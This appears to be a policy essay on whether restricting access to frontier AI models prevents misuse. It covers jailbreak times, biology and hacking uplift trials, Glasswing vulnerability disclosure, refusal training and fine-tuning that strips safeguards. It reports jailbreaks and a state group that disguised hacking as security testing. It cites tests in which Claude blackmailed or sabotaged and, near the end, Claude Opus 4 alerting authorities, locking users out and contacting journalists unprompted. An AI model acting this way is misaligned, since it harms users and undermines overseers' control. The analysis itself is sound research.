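Filters add little delay if jailbreaks, the inputs that get past a model's safeguards, are quick to find. The best-known evidence that jailbreaks have become harder to find is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025. AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in two models released six months apart. For biological misuse, they took about 10 minutes to find one in the first model and more than seven hours in the second.

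AISI's result shows that restrictions don't always leak at a constant rate. Within half a year, a developer can increase the time an expert needs for an attack about fortyfold, to seven hours. But AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and seven hours is less than one working day for a criminal group with the right skills. Someone without that experience might need far longer or never succeed.

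Many people working at once can put thousands of hours into attacking a safeguard within days. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a prototype of its classifiers. By its estimate, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt over about a week, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's much newer safeguards within about three weeks of its release.

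The provider of a hosted model can fix a weakness after learning of it, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable. An attacker then has to find another jailbreak and may lose their account while trying. A jailbreak that nobody reports can last longer, so the time researchers need to find one doesn't show how long criminals can use it.

Differences between models matter at least as much as the change over time. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI combined them with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks in 10 practical exercises without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive work, and AISI overcame DeepSeek V4 Pro's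 occasional refusals with little effort.

An attacker who can't get past the best safeguards can switch to a model with weaker ones. Stronger safeguards on hosted models limit that attacker to older capabilities, so the added protection can't last much longer than the time open-weight models take to catch up.

### Casual users, criminals and states

Access restrictions and good filters can block most casual users from the strongest models, because these users are unlikely to spend days looking for a jailbreak or to know where to buy a stolen key. But the restrictions only delay their access, since an open-weight model will probably offer a similar capability within a year. Restrictions hardly hinder casual users of weaker models. The inexperienced intruder who breached 14 companies got past them by claiming to have authorisation.

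Restrictions delay skilled criminals for less time. They can use stolen credentials, or run an open-weight model on rented machines as soon as it is published. Restrictions on the models that anyone could buy in 2026 mostly just inconvenienced them until the provider noticed what they were doing. There is better reason to think Mythos stayed out of their reach for several months.

States and large companies are the hardest to keep out. They can pay for proxy networks, use foreign subsidiaries and train their own models, so restrictions on generally available models barely hinder them. Limiting a model to vetted partners seems to delay them more. If a state stole the model's weights, that delay would end at once, and the provider could not cut off its access.

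The estimates below are for the people best able to get around each restriction, so they are closer to the minimum delay than to the average.

| Restriction | Likely delay | How firm is the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding weights and limiting a model to vetted partners | Four to seven months for hacking, and four to ten for general ability | Fairly firm for past models, because several organisations got similar results, but weaker as a forecast |
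| Postponing the release of weights | As long as the developer chooses, such as two weeks for GLM-5.3 | Firm, unless another developer publishes an equivalent first |
| Closing fraudulent accounts | About a day for an organised network | Weak, because it rests on one company's account of one campaign |
| Country limits | None if a supplier will serve a foreign subsidiary, and otherwise perhaps days | Firm for legal sales in mid-2026, but a guess for the rest |
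| Identity checks, against stolen credentials | None once a criminal has a working key, which may last for weeks | Weak, because the three-week figure comes from a single case |
| Safeguards against jailbreaks | Minutes to hours of expert work for some models, and one to three weeks for better-protected ones | Moderate for the improvement over time, but weak for the number of weeks, because the tests differed |

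## How much harm do restrictions prevent?

Keeping attackers away from an AI system prevents harm only if they would have done more damage with it than they do without it. Companies mostly report things that are easier to count, such as blocked requests and closed accounts. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, an article in a Singaporean newspaper, describes five cases in which Anthropic banned researchers outside the United States whose work might have supported biological weapons, including research on making human viruses more infectious. enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis, adds that the requests seem to have come from state laboratories, whose staff can turn to colleagues, journals and other AI models. The number of bans doesn't show whether losing an account stopped a weapons project or only delayed someone by a few hours. It also leaves out anyone who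 never tried because they expected Anthropic to catch them.

A better estimate starts from uplift, the additional harm a person can do with an AI system compared with other available tools. The estimate also depends on how many attackers would switch to another tool and how hard the rest of the attack is.

Harm prevented = attackers blocked × (a − s × b) × damage per successful attack

Here a is an attacker's chance of success with the restricted system, b is the chance with the best tool they can still get, and s is the share of attackers who carry on with that tool. Suppose a company blocks 100 attackers, of whom 10% would have succeeded. Eighty of them switch to another model, and 8% of those succeed. The company has then prevented between three and four successful attacks. If the rest of the attack were hard enough to make both success rates a tenth as high, the company would prevent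 about one successful attack for every 280 attackers it blocked.

Most trials measure how much a model helps people compared with an internet search. This overstates what a restriction achieves if attackers can use an older or open-weight model instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more useful comparison. The AI company Reflection had novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either its new model, Beam, or the open-weight Kimi K3, without telling them which. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. However, the sample was small, one result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

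### Trials with biology novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, held in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Half the participants could search the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help a novice, but not how much of that help the companies' filters would have blocked.

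Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with some steps. For instance, 68.8% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This is evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025 but is compatible with a moderate one.

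*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and found an explanation for some of the failures other than a lack of hands-on skill, which many readers had taken to be the real barrier. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and then join them together. Only 29 people in the AI group used a combination and a method that could have worked, although the original records suggested that 56 had chosen correctly. Many of the 56 had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Of the 29, 12 succeeded (41%). Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a trial with 2026 models could find more uplift, though their reanalysis can't show how much.

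AI helps novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Almost nine in ten said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. They were answering test questions and weren't openly asking for a weapon, but a careful attacker would also avoid asking openly.

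*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials and reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. On these figures, someone who lost access to Opus but kept Sonnet would still do about two-thirds as well, a much smaller loss than the 2.53 figure alone suggests.

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The people Anthropic banned were researchers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Drew Endy, a synthetic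 biologist at Stanford, however, thinks current chatbots have added relatively little risk so far. The larger concern in the *New York Times* analysis is specialised models trained directly on genetic data, some of which can already design viruses that don't exist in nature.

Even a large uplift might not raise the risk of an attack proportionally. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate harm from a trial result.

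### AI-assisted hacking

Hacking provides more direct evidence because people already do it with AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The group got Claude to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing, and it relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, treated AI-assisted hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real, partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups in 2026.

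A state could have hired more hackers, so AI probably helped this group more by saving labour than by giving it new abilities. The inexperienced intruder who breached 14 companies may have gained much more. But both used AI that was on sale to the public, so withholding only the strongest models wouldn't have stopped either.

How much withholding the strongest models achieves depends on how much better they are than other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models develop exploits (working methods of attacking through a software flaw) rather than how well they find flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold much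 more widely, was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given some of them Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if that much had been spent on using them. Curl's developers had already checked the code of their widely used data transfer program with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

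No catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, but this is weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. Sceptics cite the release because GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI explains that some of those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy to separate the two models. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much better at developing exploits.

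How much harm restrictions prevent depends largely on the target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a jump in the model's ability to carry out simulated attacks, but Quinn reports in the technology publication Digit that AISI couldn't tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. If the model mainly helps against weak defences, schools, hospitals and small firms have the most to gain from keeping it away from attackers.

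### What restrictions cost legitimate users

Campbell's data on students defending live systems are unusually clear evidence of this drawback. There is less evidence for biology and other sciences. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) gave four models 73 harmless science and mathematics prompts written in the style of a novice. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the sparsest answers and seems to have wrongly refused some prompts. Gemini 3 Pro was much more helpful, but it also kept answering as a conversation moved from poison ivy to crowded public transport. These are one person's prompts, but the results show that caution and helpfulness can harm different people.

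David Kainer, a computational biologist at the University of Queensland, warns that strict limits could obstruct useful research because harmful and ordinary studies often use very similar methods. The value of experiments that were never run is hard to estimate. A refusal that delays a researcher by ten minutes matters little, but one that makes her abandon a vaccine project could lead to deaths, and both add the same amount to a refusal rate.

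Excluding defenders from a model altogether may do more harm than refusing some of their requests. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its May update on the programme, reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those customers were mostly companies repairing their own code. About 50 Glasswing partners had access to Mythos at the time, and everyone else had to defend themselves with a weaker model.

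### Buying time for defenders

In her 2025 essay, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare. It begins when we know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that capability becomes widely available. In that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, invest in vaccines that work against many viruses, or help power companies improve their security.

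Delaying wide access can lengthen the buffer. Predicting dangerous capabilities better can also lengthen it, without restricting anyone, because defenders can start earlier. Toner thought in 2025 that people could already predict models able to help novices create known pathogens, so by her account defenders should have started then.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, than on the delay itself. Their main precedent is software that finds flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone could download them, but defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that government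 help might have reduced the damage. They also accept that restricting advanced AI may be useful in the short run.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for reducing the harm that a given spread of AI capabilities would cause, as well as trying to limit the spread.

How much is the extra time worth? If defenders fix a share r of the remaining weaknesses each month, the proportion they remove in t months is

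1 − (1 − r)^t

If defenders fix 15% of the remaining weaknesses each month, a six-month delay gives them time to fix about 62% before attackers get the capability, compared with 11% if they fix 2% a month.

| Fixed each month | Removed after 4 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 11% | 22% |
| 3% | 11% | 17% | 31% |
| 6% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| 15% | 48% | 62% | 86% |

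Defenders who complete 15% of repairs a month get more done in four months than those who complete 3% a month do in a year. For slow defenders, speeding up repairs may therefore be a better use of resources than extending the restriction.

How quickly organisations actually fix software flaws varies a lot. Business Standard's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* cites one study in which organisations took 358 days to fix half of the flaws in their third-party software, or about 6% of the remaining flaws each month. Another study found that serious flaws in applications took an average of 55 days to fix, but such an average leaves out flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

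The delay is less valuable than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, an attacker may need only one weakness. If a hospital has ten, and each has a 62% chance of being fixed within six months, there is still a 99% chance that at least one remains. Second, the restriction can slow defenders too. If they would fix 15% of the weaknesses a month with the restricted model but only 5% without it, they would fix 26% in six months instead of 62%. It therefore matters who receives access during the delay.

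### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a real test of this strategy. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the project began, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These companies employ people to repair their own products, so a few months' head start probably helps them a lot.

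By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and the maintainers had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that so few flaws had been fixed and objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the details.

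Projects have since patched more flaws, but the backlog has also grown. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of every severity to open-source projects, which had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The 532 new patches over about five months imply that projects repaired roughly 3% of the average backlog each month. The true rate may be higher, since some reports are mistaken and projects sometimes fix flaws without announcing it.

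VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this is lower than Anthropic's figure of 629. VulnCheck counted only the findings marked "fixed" on Anthropic's public list, whereas Anthropic counts every flaw for which the maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered its report. Most of the 37,966 findings had never reached a maintainer, so the share fixed doesn't show how fast maintainers work. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and has some interest in the subject, but its complaint about the burden on maintainers is well supported. The curl developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's newer scanning service.

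VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it traces to Anthropic, and sees this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally be a sign of success, because a flaw is less useful to attackers if defenders find and fix it first. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing which flaws attackers would have found on their own.

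Open-source projects have too few people to fix security flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get around nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70, it told Infosecurity Magazine for *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. In mid-2026, companies announced at least five joint efforts to help, and in July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting and repair of flaws. Paying more maintainers would probably make any future delay in access to AI more useful than this one was.

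### Is resilience a real alternative?

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies and industries, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. This is a fair criticism of governments, but it's also a problem for the proposal, because relying on resilience is risky if governments are bad at the work it requires. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short or the adaptations too difficult, and that AI-assisted attacks could still do enormous damage.

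Some resilience measures also involve checking people. DNA synthesis screening is a popular example of resilience because it works whether or not an attacker used AI. The supplier compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and, if the order looks dangerous, why they want it. AI companies use the same kind of identity check. Checking DNA customers affects far fewer people than checking chatbot users would, and an order is stronger evidence of intent than a question because it is a step towards making something physical.

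Screening has also had large gaps. In an experiment that Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers sent disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In June 2026, AI scientists and company executives signed an open letter asking for tighter controls on synthetic DNA. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering it, to "tempered praise" from experts, according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Buyers could still turn to suppliers in other countries.

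Governments are starting to fund other defences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The lab's work includes speeding up vaccine research. The research organisation RAND, also cited in the article, thinks no single safeguard is enough and would combine access restrictions with screening of materials, detection of misuse and deterrence.

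### Four kinds of misuse

For **cyberattacks**, limiting the strongest models to defenders for a few months is probably worthwhile, because large companies have shown they can use the time. It helps organisations that patch slowly much less, and it would help more if the people who maintain open-source software had access and funding. Filters on ordinary models are harder to justify, because they measurably hinder defenders and attackers can choose from several similar models.

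The case for restricting help with **biological weapons** rests on the size of the possible harm. There is no good evidence that restrictions have prevented an attack, and the laboratory trial suggests that the models of 2025 wouldn't have helped many novices carry one out. But suppose a restriction lowered the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would save an expected 1,000 lives a year, though the change would be too small to detect in the record of attacks. A six-month delay is also less useful than it is in software, because vaccines take years to develop and stockpile. Restrictions on the most dangerous biological subjects and better DNA screening are both worth having, since each could stop an attacker whom the other misses.

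**Fraud** usually requires a much less capable model. An older model can write a convincing email, and copying a voice is cheap. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. A call to a known telephone number might have stopped this, whatever software the criminals used. At a bank that is a Glasswing partner, Mythos Preview helped to stop a $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. That is a single case from the company that sells the model, but it shows that AI can help most against fraud by catching suspicious transfers. Restrictions on frontier models probably prevent little fraud, and better checks on payments would prevent more.

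**Sexual deepfakes**, fake sexual images of real people, also require little capability, but resilience against them is weak. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but a victim can't make people forget an image, and platforms often remove it only after others have copied it. Many people who make these images are casual users. In January 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and children in photographs, until the company restricted such edits. Some of them presumably moved to open-weight models or apps made for the purpose, though it's unclear how many. Others would only have done it because the tool was readily available. Popular services can stop those people by refusing such requests, without checking anyone's identity.

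## Can a well-trained model replace control over who uses it?

A chatbot trained to refuse requests for sexual deepfakes can do so without checking anyone's identity, and the alignment-based approach would extend this to other kinds of misuse. If a model could reliably recognise and decline harmful work, companies would have less reason to check passports or store conversations, and governments would have fewer records to demand. A state that licenses AI is unlikely to deny its own police a licence, but a model that declines to plan harassment campaigns can refuse officials, including the police, as easily as anyone else.

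That seems to have happened in October 2025, when a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included spreading negative comments about her and sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement and reports that ChatGPT refused to help. In *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*, Savov quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, who saw no basis for the accusation.

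ChatGPT could refuse the request without identifying the user. But OpenAI could describe the request four months later only because it had inspected the account. A company can train its model to refuse and still log everything, so users gain privacy only if the company also gives up some of its monitoring. A company can also choose not to treat all users equally. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when the work involves classified material.

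### How developers train a model to refuse

Many developers start by having people compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer a polite refusal over instructions for making a bomb, the main model learns to refuse.

Other methods start with written principles. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how governments and companies could abuse alignment techniques, describes two. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", a model criticises and revises answers according to a set of principles, and the developer uses the results in place of human preferences. In OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", the model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers.

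No set of training examples can include every harmful request, so a model has to apply what it has learned to unfamiliar ones. Some of the most detailed recent evidence on how well models do this is about misconduct by the model itself, not misuse by its users. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

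The most efficient training data consisted of conversations, quite different from the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation tests, and the model trained on the conversations also behaved better in a broader assessment.

Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that developers should teach a model why something is wrong as well as what to refuse, though the study didn't measure how often a model helps malicious users. They also found that Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, wasn't enough once the model worked as an agent. A model might similarly refuse a question about hacking but do the same work as one step in a programming task. GLM-5.2, for instance, refused most openly malicious requests but none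 of the practical exercises that left the purpose unstated.

Other attempts to make good behaviour carry over to new situations have been less successful. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company would need much more dependable training than this to stop monitoring accounts and rely on its model to refuse harmful work.

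### When someone else has the weights

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further, and this is usually enough to remove refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps, each of which slightly adjusts the model's parameters. One of the stronger safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it. A business could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

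O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning dangerous information. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents from the training data that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This strict filter removed about 8% of the documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents for the final stage of training. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' other abilities.

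The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about related biology. The models still substantially resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. But the attack took only 17 hours on two powerful chips, which would cost about $100 to rent at $3 per chip per hour.

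Finding suitable text may be harder than renting the chips. The attack dataset and accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. But an attacker may not need to retrain the model, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the conversation or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with pasted information.

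Filtering can also leave much of the knowledge in place. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. The filtered model lost 33% of its advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a method that suppresses knowledge, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used about one training step in 50 to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. That is more than 20 times as many as a model with filtering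 alone needed, but only about as much text as 15 or 20 books.

A model that can predict the text of medical papers doesn't necessarily know the facts in them. Even after longer fine-tuning, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone. This may partly explain why filtering looks so much weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment than in O'Brien and colleagues', who tested knowledge of biology with multiple-choice questions. The suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology.

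These methods work better against some kinds of misuse than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to insult people or obey harmful requests. Writing a fraudulent email requires no rare knowledge that a developer could remove. Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Finding software flaws is probably one of these, since a model that can repair code can often attack it too.

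Filtering training data is more promising in biology. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering is already the main safeguard for specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other animals, plants, and other organisms with complex cells. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models but recommends combining it with others, partly because researchers don't yet know exactly which training text produces which capability.

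### What the text of a request leaves out

Even when a developer keeps control of its model, training can't provide information about who is using it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* argues that models sometimes make arbitrary choices because they lack the request's real-world context. More training may help a model detect subtle clues, but some requests contain none.

If legitimate and malicious users send identical requests, the model can only refuse the same share of each group. In Anderljung and Hazell's formula, the Targetedness Ratio is then 1, assuming that a refusal affects both groups equally. Refusing does more good than harm only if the Value Ratio is above 1, which means that such requests do more harm than good overall. That could well be true of requests to make a virus more infectious, but it probably isn't true of requests to find flaws in a program, which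 engineers make all the time.

An attacker can also divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. Their operators asked ChatGPT to write code that would log in to several social media platforms automatically and manage interactions there. They also asked it to extract usernames, remove links and format data for worksheets. A marketing department could make all of these requests, and a model that refused them would be much less useful.

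To notice such a project, the company needs to monitor accounts, which a well-trained model was supposed to make unnecessary. Even monitoring fails if the operator divides the work between companies. For example, a user who placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites had ChatGPT write image prompts for Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people running such operations may use different models at different stages.

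### What happened after ChatGPT refused

The campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. At the end of October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had broadly followed the original plan. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refused to help with the planning but doesn't mention any refusal to edit the report. An organisation can therefore carry out a harmful project by other means and still use the model to write it up.

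It isn't clear which AI tools the campaign used instead, if any. The user wrote that teams in their province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and nothing connects those models to the plan against Takaichi. However, one account that used the campaign's hashtag posted five cartoons, four of them labeled as AI-generated. The cartoons didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models.

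The campaign reached very few people. By late November, none of the videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the campaign's most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. We can't tell whether ChatGPT's help would have made the campaign more successful, but losing the accounts probably hurt it more than losing a planning assistant. The wider programme seems to have had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so its planners could manage without a chatbot, but someone working alone would have fewer alternatives.

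OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. This may be because the models refused harmful requests, or because they could add little to what hackers could already do.

### Could a censor use the same training?

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods can serve whoever decides what the model should do. A developer can use the same training to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb or from discussing a massacre. Governments can order companies to suppress discussion of a massacre, and the owners of AI companies can impose their own views without an order.

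Most of their evidence comes from China. The country's rules require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values", and companies remove politically sensitive material from training data. The internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing a model's answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Filtering can also affect models elsewhere, because foreign developers train on Chinese text already shaped by censorship. Some Western models give more censored answers in Simplified Chinese than in other languages.

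Ball and Hackemann also cite Grok. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon changed, apparently because of changes to its system prompt (the hidden instructions that a provider places before each conversation). Some of those changes also led Grok to praise Hitler.

This is good evidence that governments and owners use alignment methods for political purposes, but weaker evidence that progress in alignment research has made censorship much easier. China censored the internet long before it had chatbots, and several of the examples involve simple techniques, such as keyword lists and edited instructions. As Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, a government can also ban a foreign model.

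Newer training methods may be more useful to censors. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different written specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and found that the models could end up with different values. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining principles worked better than only showing examples of good behaviour. A government might therefore get more reliable censorship by teaching a model an ideology than by giving it 10,000 questions to refuse, although neither experiment tested this.

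More durable safeguards would also help censors. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Perplexity could do this because refusals are fairly easy to train away. If developers find a way to stop criminals from removing a model's safeguards, governments could use the same method to stop citizens from removing censorship. Ball and Hackemann discuss a libertarian view of jailbreaks as "freedom insurance", much like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship.

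Censorship doesn't require state surveillance, though. A model can refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre without recording who asked about it. The censorship objection therefore supports a broader worry about government power, but not the claim that restrictions lead governments to collect more information about people.

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They also recommend independent audits, better tests for censorship and a wide choice of competing models. A wide choice is one of the best protections against a censored model, but it also helps attackers find a model that won't refuse.

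### Models that report their users

A model that has learned to care about preventing harm might intervene against its users as well as refuse their requests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described tests in which the model reported apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative. In one test, the model worked for a fictional drug company, with access to email and instructions to act boldly according to its values. It found evidence that the company was falsifying clinical trial results and wrote to the US authorities. In other tests, it locked users out of computer systems or contacted journalists.

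Anthropic said that earlier models had sometimes done the same, though less readily. After many users objected, an Anthropic researcher explained that the behaviour didn't occur in normal use because it required unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools. Independent developers soon got similar results from other companies' models, including DeepSeek-R1.

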